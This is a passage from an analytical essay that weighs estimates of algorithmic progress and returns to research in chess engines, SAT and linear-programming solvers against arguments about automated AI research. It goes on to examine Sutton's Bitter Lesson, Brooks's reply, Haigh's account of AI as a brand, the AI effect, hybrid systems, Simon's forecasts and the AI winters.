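Measured in doublings, the algorithmic gain for linear programs was about three quarters of the hardware gain, which is within Grace's range. For mixed-integer programs it was 1.3 times the hardware gain. A factor of 50 over two decades is a doubling every three and a half years, much slower than the yearly doubling Grace found for some solvers. The periods differ, but the gap is in the direction one would expect from Grace's warning about selection.

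Speed-up factors understate progress on problems that the old programs could not finish. In a recent benchmark, 62 per cent of the problems took more than 24 hours with the old programs and an average of 104 seconds with the new ones.

These are successful fields. Ho and colleagues also describe a 2021 survey by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems of moderate size, 30 to 43 per cent of the families improved faster than hardware, while many others hardly improved.

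### What a doubling of research buys

Rates of progress do not show how much effort the progress took. Economists use an equation for this that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, so the left side is its growth rate. I is the amount of research, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles, unless research increases.

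The return to research is r = λ/β. To see what it means, suppose that efficiency grows at a steady rate.

1. The left side is constant, so the right side must be constant too.
2. Each time A doubles, A^(−β) shrinks by a factor of 2^β.
3. To make up for this, I^λ has to grow by 2^β, so I has to grow by 2^(β/λ), which is 2^(1/r).

One doubling of research therefore pays for r doublings of efficiency. If r is ½, research has to quadruple every time efficiency doubles.

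Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on their own software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so I = cA for some constant c. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β (r > 1), the exponent is positive, so each improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. The growth rate stays constant when r = 1 and falls when r < 1. Steady growth requires research to increase by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time efficiency doubles. Automation doubles it, which is more than enough when r > 1.

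The argument assumes that the stock of computers stays fixed and that research needs only researchers. If research also needs experiments on ever larger computers, extra researchers help less.

### Estimates from chess and solvers

Erdil and colleagues had the best data for Stockfish from 2013 to 2024. They converted gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency by working out how much faster a computer would have to be to give the same improvement, with about 99 Elo points equal to a doubling of speed. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, a network of computers that plays games to check whether a proposed change to Stockfish helps.

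| Area | Time for efficiency to double | λ | r | Uncertainty in r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | About 1½ years | 0.39 | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 2.14 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.26 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.41 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |

The ranges in the last three rows are 90 per cent intervals. The chess estimate is only a little more than one standard error below 1, so the data do not rule out accelerating growth. They also give evidence that more testing led to faster progress (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues could not show the same for research and productivity in the US economy as a whole.

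The estimate of r depends heavily on the method. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 per cent a year and its testing 23 per cent, and dividing these rates gives r = 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. Better statistics would not remove two other problems. Volunteers may run more tests when the project is going well, so progress could partly cause the increase in testing. Fishtest also measures computer time, whereas the argument about automated research concerns researchers' work.

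The estimate for SAT is the highest but much weaker, because it rests on a single data point. According to the abstract of the time-leap study, algorithms had at least as much impact as hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware to get a two-year doubling for solvers, but the experiment counted solved formulas and did not measure how quickly solvers improved. Grace's competition figures of 5 to 15 per cent a year imply a doubling every 5 to 14 years. With those rates, simple division would give an r between about 0.6 and 1.7 instead of 4.2. This range is no more reliable than the original figure, since Grace's data cover only 2007 to 2011, but it includes returns both below and above 1.

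Research input for SAT, linear programming and computer vision was measured as the number of people who published papers on the subject. The SAT estimate is high largely because that number grew slowly, by roughly 8 per cent a year. Its λ of 2.14 would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than four times as fast. Researchers get in each other's way, so it is more likely that some of the progress came from people or computers that the count missed.

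### How arguments about an intelligence explosion use the figures

*GATE* (2025) presents an economic model of AI automation with a default return of 1.25 for software. The figure comes from Erdil and colleagues, with computer vision and chess as the examples, although their estimate for chess is well below 1.25. The model allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in its version of β, so it leaves open whether the return is above or below 1.

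Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, leave out chess and solvers. They rely on a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for three areas of AI research. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals for two of the areas include values below 1. Averaged over the areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31 per cent and the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

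With Stockfish's λ and β in the same calculation, each doubling takes 6 per cent longer than the last, and nine doublings take a little over four years, compared with almost three and a half at a constant rate. So with a return slightly below 1, automated research would continue to advance, at least for many doublings, but without the explosion.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may be too high, because AI training compute grew rapidly in the years the data cover and some software improvements work only at large scale. In the SAT experiment, for example, the solvers of 2016 to 2019 solved an average of 41 more formulas than the older ones on the old computer and 111 more on the new one.

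Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return for leading AI companies. Ho and colleagues had found that the training compute language models need for a given performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent interval 5 to 14 months), so efficiency nearly tripled each year. Staff and computing for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues divide one rate by the other and get a return of 1. The same simple division gave an answer almost three times too high for Stockfish. They defend it by saying that progress has been steady, which is the condition under which it works.

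For the process to sustain itself, a more capable model has to help researchers by a large enough amount. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, doubling training compute or efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, research output also has to double over those 4.5 points, or rise by about 15 per cent per point. A rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, though it is rising.

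That threshold moves in inverse proportion to r:

| Return used | Value of r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | About 19% |
| AI companies | 1 | About 15% |
| Three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | About 13% to 8% |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | About 4% |

The present gain of 9 per cent would already be enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration under the SAT figure, but less than half of what is needed under the chess figure. Swapping in these figures is only illustrative, because Cunningham and colleagues count computing as well as people as research input, but it shows how much the result depends on which record one trusts.

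Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to what people infer from a return above 1. In the standard equation, efficiency then reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. If each round of AI building a better AI takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity. Ord also points out that A in these models measures efficiency, so they describe a growing number of equally able researchers and leave out any gain in intelligence. (Ord's r is 1 + λ − β, which differs from λ/β but crosses 1 at the same point.)

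### Whether narrow programs are a fair guide

A solver does one job, so progress means getting the same kind of answer sooner. General AI systems also gain new abilities, which a measure of speed does not capture. Stockfish cannot work on its own code, so its history contains no feedback loop in which better versions help write later ones.

The lack of a loop matters less than it seems, because the return to research measures how quickly ideas become harder to find in a field, whoever is looking for them. People looked for ideas in chess programming in much the same way as in AI. Cunningham and colleagues also argue that a loop needs only the ability to improve algorithms. That skill is fairly narrow and its results are easy to check, so AI's progress on it could accelerate without AI becoming equally good at other work.

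Their model also gives a reason for caution about narrow records. If training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, eliminating the computing for one of them at most doubles the overall efficiency. A single solver is like one of these processes, so its record might show a high return while the whole system hardly improves. AI-led research has already produced a similarly lopsided advance. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 settled a theoretical question but do not speed up any formula that engineers need to solve.

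The main argument for using solvers to measure AI progress is that their performance is well recorded. SAT competitions have published detailed results since 2002, and anyone can play two versions of Stockfish against each other. Researchers can also run a modern solver on a 1999 computer, whereas nobody could train a modern language model on one. Ho and colleagues had to use statistics to separate the effect of better software from that of more computing power, relying on data from 231 language models and an assumed formula for how a model's performance depends on its size and training data.

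This advantage holds when comparing algorithms with hardware, where the solvers provide the best evidence available and Grace, Koch and the time-leap experiment broadly agree. It mostly disappears when estimating the return to research, which also requires a record of effort. SAT and linear programming have good records of results, but their estimates of r are each based on a single rate of progress and a count of authors. Only chess has frequent data on both results and effort.

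Even the chess record belongs only partly to the older tradition. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network to the hand-written search, and Erdil and colleagues had to choose a statistical model that allows for such jumps. A measure limited to neural networks would cover Stockfish only from 2020 on, and a measure limited to hand-written programs would cover only the years before. The estimate of 0.83 uses data from both periods.

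## What the older traditions are said to show about AI's past and future

People who argue about AI's future often appeal to its history. Some conclude that methods that rely on hand-coded knowledge always lose in the end. Others argue that the name "AI" covers technologies with little in common, that methods stop being called AI once they succeed, or that the best systems will combine learning with logic. Two other arguments, about failed forecasts and AI winters, depend heavily on which programs count as AI.

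### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published a short essay in March 2019 that people in the AI industry still cite to justify building larger models. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, reasons as follows:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers mostly work as if the amount they have were fixed.
2. On a fixed computer, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task.
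3. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added knowledge complicates the program so that it makes poor use of faster computers.
4. A general method that can use any amount of computation eventually overtakes it.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes with networks that learn their own features.

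Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" supports some methods older than neural networks. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that can use unlimited computation, and he counts Deep Blue's chess victory as evidence for the lesson even though learning played little part in the win. He argues against relying on hand-built knowledge. That criticism applies to XCON's rules, most hand-written grammars and Cyc, although the essay mentions none of them. It does not apply to a SAT solver, which has no built-in knowledge of the circuits it checks and relies on search.

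The history is more complicated than the essay suggests. Deep Blue searched on a huge scale, but its designers wrote most of its evaluation features by hand. Faster computers do little for some general methods, such as the early SAT solver GRASP. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that the lesson does call for sophisticated algorithms, as long as they scale with computation. This condition accounts for GRASP's more successful descendants, but it makes the lesson less useful as advice, because researchers often have to try algorithms to learn which ones scale.

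The lesson also gives no date by which general methods will overtake hand-written rules. Canada's weather service translated its forecasts with hand-written rules for 24 years, so waiting for a general method in 1977 would have been a poor choice.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, replied within a week. He argues in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems still rely on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the network, choose how to train it, and label millions of examples to show it what to learn. The convolutional networks that Sutton praised have a human idea built into them, that an object stays the same wherever it appears in a picture.

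Brooks also thought that such networks lacked knowledge they needed. One network trained for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People do not make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light.

The rest of the reply is about the money and energy that computing requires. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

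Sutton had already partly conceded Brooks's point about design by noting that vision networks still build in convolution, but later results weakened it. In 2020 Google researchers presented an image model with very little built-in knowledge of pictures. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 14 million to 300 million. Brooks's point about cost has held up better. Training compute has grown much faster than the price of computation has fallen, so much of that growth has come from companies spending more.

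### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton does not count language models as a clear example of the lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel pointed out that people use the essay to defend scaling up language models. Sutton replied that these models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

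Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton saw no objection in principle, but said that in practice people who started from human knowledge had always become locked into it.

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that the lab aims to build an agent that keeps learning on about 20 watts. *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) reports that Sutton told journalists that month he was somewhat disappointed that the industry had concentrated on human data for eight years. He told Sequoia Capital that language models were an amazing scientific breakthrough in an area that had been a holdout for symbolic methods, but that fluent language was only about a quarter of intelligence.

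The meaning of "human knowledge" changed between the essay and the interviews. In 2019 it meant what researchers build into a program. The essay counts statistical speech recognition as a victory over such knowledge, although IBM's recogniser took its word probabilities entirely from text that people had written. By that standard, language models are a victory too. They are a doubtful case only if the knowledge in training data also counts as human knowledge, which would make IBM's system doubtful as well.

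In June 2026, Sutton made the stronger claim that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). But the new 3-SAT algorithms and the solutions to other open problems that AI models found that October are real discoveries. Sutton can reply, as he told Patel, that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known and a system can have the goal of finding a proof. His claim may still hold for the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions, but that is much narrower than the claim he made in June.

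### AI as a brand

The historian Thomas Haigh draws a different conclusion from the same history. He writes on his website's *AI History Project* page that there is "very little technical continuity" in the technologies, applications, funding and research questions called AI since the 1950s. He therefore treats AI as a brand and traces the promises attached to it. In *History of AI series in CACM*, a January 2025 message to fellow historians in SIGCIS, he announced a forthcoming MIT Press book of about 50,000 words with the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*.

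Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, compares the AI of the 1970s to 1990s with the AI of this century. People wrote the rules in the older programs, while modern systems learn from large amounts of data. Governments paid for most of the earlier work, and investors pay for most of the current work. Both eras have had a demand for the fastest computers, a loose connection to human thought, and a great deal of hype.

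Neural-network researchers did well for years without calling their work AI. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students, working at Microsoft for a summer, matched in a few months a speech recogniser that a large company had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton's group entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network running on graphics processors, in an image-recognition competition, where it far outperformed programs that specialists had refined for years. Companies and researchers mostly described this work as machine learning or deep learning, and the term "machine learning" became more common in books than "artificial intelligence".

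The name "artificial intelligence" returned in the late 2010s and early 2020s. Wooldridge wrote in a 2021 book that many machine learning experts would be surprised and perhaps irritated to have their work called AI. Haigh thinks this claim was already out of date when the book appeared. He finds the name's return odd because the computer industry usually gives old ideas new names, and here it gave new technology an old one. His explanation is that everyone knows artificial intelligence from films, while "large language model" sounds technical. He adds that the founders of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to talk about general intelligence, and the old name made this sound plausible.

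Haigh states this as a conviction and does not test it. Part of the change may have a simpler explanation. By the early 2020s neural networks could converse, write and play Go at the highest level, the kinds of things people had always meant by artificial intelligence. The Dartmouth proposal had also included neural networks, so there was an old precedent for calling them AI.

AI's history has more technical continuity than the idea of a brand suggests. AlphaZero combined tree search with learning from its own searches, as Samuel's checkers program had in the 1950s. Haigh himself describes AI from the 1960s to the 1980s as an ordinary branch of computer science, with its own courses, journals and textbooks. He also rejects the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that the founders should have called the field "applied statistics", arguing in Communications of the ACM that the methods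 dominant from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics.

The 2025 column also calls language models "engines of bullshit". Haigh had tried six altered versions of a well-known game-show puzzle on ChatGPT, which gave the wrong advice each time. Those tests used 2024 models, so they are weak evidence about the models that solved open mathematical problems two years later, and the column's history of the name does not depend on them.

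### Did successful methods lose the name?

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, remarked that "intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Many AI researchers believe that, similarly, people stop calling a method AI once it works and treat it as ordinary software. This is called the AI effect. If it is real, the older traditions look like failures partly because people no longer count their successes as AI.

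If the claim is true, we would expect people to call a method AI before it succeeds and to stop calling it AI because it succeeded. Only some of the usual examples fit this pattern.

| Method | What happened to the name | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding routes with A* | It came out of AI research on a robot. Textbooks still teach it as AI, but few drivers would call a route planner AI. | Yes, outside the field |
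| Chess by search | After 1997, researchers who had built human knowledge into their programs dismissed Deep Blue as "brute force". Textbooks kept it as AI. | Partly |
| Expert systems | In the 1990s companies sold the same idea as "business logic". | Doubtful, since the market had just collapsed |
| Speech recognition at IBM | IBM did not class the work as AI in the 1970s, but used the name for its quiz program Watson in 2011. | No |
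| Neural networks | Companies adopted the name AI after the networks had succeeded. | No, the reverse |

Expert systems are the most instructive case. People were most eager to call them AI in the 1980s, when they were selling well, and renamed them after sales fell. A bad reputation explains the renaming better than success does. The field as a whole followed the same pattern, with books mentioning AI more often during the expert systems boom and less often after the bust.

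These examples are also a poor sample, because people who believe in the AI effect collected most of them. A fair test would start with a list of all the methods presented at one AI conference, for example in 1980. Researchers would record which ones came into wide use, then compare how often newspapers and textbooks called each method AI before and after. The comparison would have to include the methods that never caught on, since the AI effect implies that they keep the name.

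The AI effect also does not explain which older programs are missing from Epoch AI's dataset, because Epoch's rules exclude both little-used programs such as MYCIN and widely used ones such as SAT solvers.

### The case for hybrid systems

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who wrote with Cyc's founder, argues that neural networks need help from symbolic methods. One of his examples is a network trained to copy binary numbers using only even ones, which all end in 0. Given an odd number, it typically still outputs a 0 at the end. A person would see that the rule is to copy any input. Marcus concluded that networks generalise badly beyond their training examples unless they can apply operations to variables, as a Prolog rule does. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he proposed systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning.

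In a lecture the same year, Henry Kautz, a computer scientist known for work on SAT solvers, sorted the possible combinations into six types. The examples here include later systems.

| Combination | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | A language model |
| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo, whose tree search consulted its networks |
| A network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them | A program that identifies the objects in a picture, then answers questions by logic |
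| A symbolic program supplies training data | The chess network that learned from Stockfish's scores |
| A network's structure is built from rules | A network wired to match a set of logical rules |
| A network calls a symbolic program while it works | A language model that checks its proof in Lean as it writes |

Kautz considered the last type the most promising. The results of 2026 support that judgement, since the proof checker Lean lets mathematicians trust proofs that nobody has time to read. Search also makes learned game programs such as AlphaGo Zero much stronger.

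The results count more strongly against the claim that networks cannot reason well unless developers build symbolic machinery into them. For many of the new theorems, models used Lean only after they had found the argument, and no hand-written reasoning program guided Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The models had learned from data and practice how to work with symbols. Defenders of hybrid systems can point out that the models still failed on most of the problems they attempted, so a separate check remains essential. This supports using a symbolic checker, but Marcus had asked for considerably more than a checker.

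In 2025 Marcus argued that language models that run computer code had vindicated his prediction about hybrid systems. These models do combine a neural network with a symbolic program. But if any use of software makes a system a hybrid, the prediction was very likely to come true, and the first of Kautz's types includes every language model, even one that uses no other software. A stronger version of the prediction is that systems designed with explicit knowledge and reasoning will outperform systems that learn them. So far, the leading general models have not supported this.

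Programs that check answers also exist for only some subjects. Lean can reject a faulty proof, and a compiler can reject some faulty programs, but no program can verify that a doctor has chosen the right antibiotic. In such fields a hybrid would need the kind of knowledge that MYCIN's developers spent years extracting from specialists, and people would have to keep it correct.

### What Simon's forecasts count against

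Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". He also expected them to match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within a decade, as Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM). Simon thought machines would replace professionals first, leaving a larger share of people to push wheelbarrows or drive elephants.

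In 1958 Simon and Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast came true after 39 years, through tree search. The theorem took about as long, if one counts the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for some sixty years when an automated theorem prover solved it in 1996. Both successes came from the older tradition, so the forecasts were right about what its methods could do but underestimated the time needed.

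Haigh compares Simon with today's company leaders. In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI expected general intelligence within four or five years, and Elon Musk expected it within one or two. Musk's deadline has nearly passed, and AI still cannot do everything that people do. Altman's deadline is 2028 or 2029.

Those who think the comparison unfair reply that Simon was forecasting the progress of a different technology. His programs ran into the combinatorial explosion, and people had to write down all the knowledge they used. Systems that learn from data mostly don't need hand-written knowledge, and they avoid much of the combinatorial explosion. Simon also had only a few programs for logic and puzzles to extrapolate from, with no record of steady improvement, while forecasters now have more than a decade of measurements of computation, efficiency and test scores.

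This is a good reply to anyone who cites Simon as evidence that learning systems will stall, but it leaves out what the forecasters have in common. According to Haigh, early AI researchers depended on a few wealthy sponsors and had to persuade them that spectacular success was close. Companies raising money from investors have a similar incentive. Simon also generalised from tasks that suited his programs to everything people do in organisations. Someone who extrapolates from mathematics, where answers are easy to check, to all work may be making the same mistake.

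Whichever scope one chooses must also apply to successes. Someone who dismisses Simon's forecasts because they concerned hand-written programs should not cite the progress of SAT solvers and early chess programs as evidence that AI will improve quickly. Grace's estimates of algorithmic progress, for example, rest mostly on such programs. A sceptic who excludes the successes of search likewise has to explain why forecasts from the 1960s count.

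Haigh notes that predictions about computer graphics and databases in the same years were also too optimistic, and that both fields eventually surpassed them. Pessimists made wrong forecasts too, including the experts whom AlphaGo surprised in 2016.

### Whether the AI winters happened

Many histories describe two AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed, one from roughly 1974 to 1980 and another from the late 1980s. Accounts of the first usually start with Lighthill's 1973 report. Haigh argues that there was no general decline in that period. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists.

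SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, having grown about 23 per cent a year during what should have been the field's worst years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's growth was not simply a result of more people joining the society. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Mentions of artificial intelligence in books also became more frequent through the 1970s.

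Membership figures measure interest, however, while the traditional story is mainly about money. Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered. In 1973 the United States Congress barred ARPA, their main sponsor, from paying for research without a direct military purpose. People from these laboratories later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their experience shaped the history. In Britain, the Science Research Council had commissioned Lighthill's report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The evidence suggests a funding crisis at a few prominent places within a growing field. The membership figures come from one American society, so they cannot show what happened elsewhere, and Haigh calls his data only a first step.

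Haigh has no such doubts about the later winter. The name dates from the boom before it, when some researchers compared a possible collapse of AI funding to a nuclear winter. DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987. The market for expert systems shrank because companies found that programs meant to replace specialists needed new specialists to maintain them. By 1989, Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

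Haigh has found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses during this winter or that many AI professors moved to other subjects. In 1991, Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM, a model curriculum from the ACM and another professional society made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas that every computer science student should cover, although it allotted them only nine hours of lectures.

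The attendance figures also depend on what counts as an AI conference. In the 1980s two general meetings dominated the field. By the early 2010s researchers were spread over about a dozen, including separate ones for robots, vision and neural networks. NeurIPS and the journal *Machine Learning* both began within a year of the attendance peak. If AI means the symbolic tradition, it had a boom followed by two lean decades, but most people now also count machine learning, whose research community was growing through the same years.
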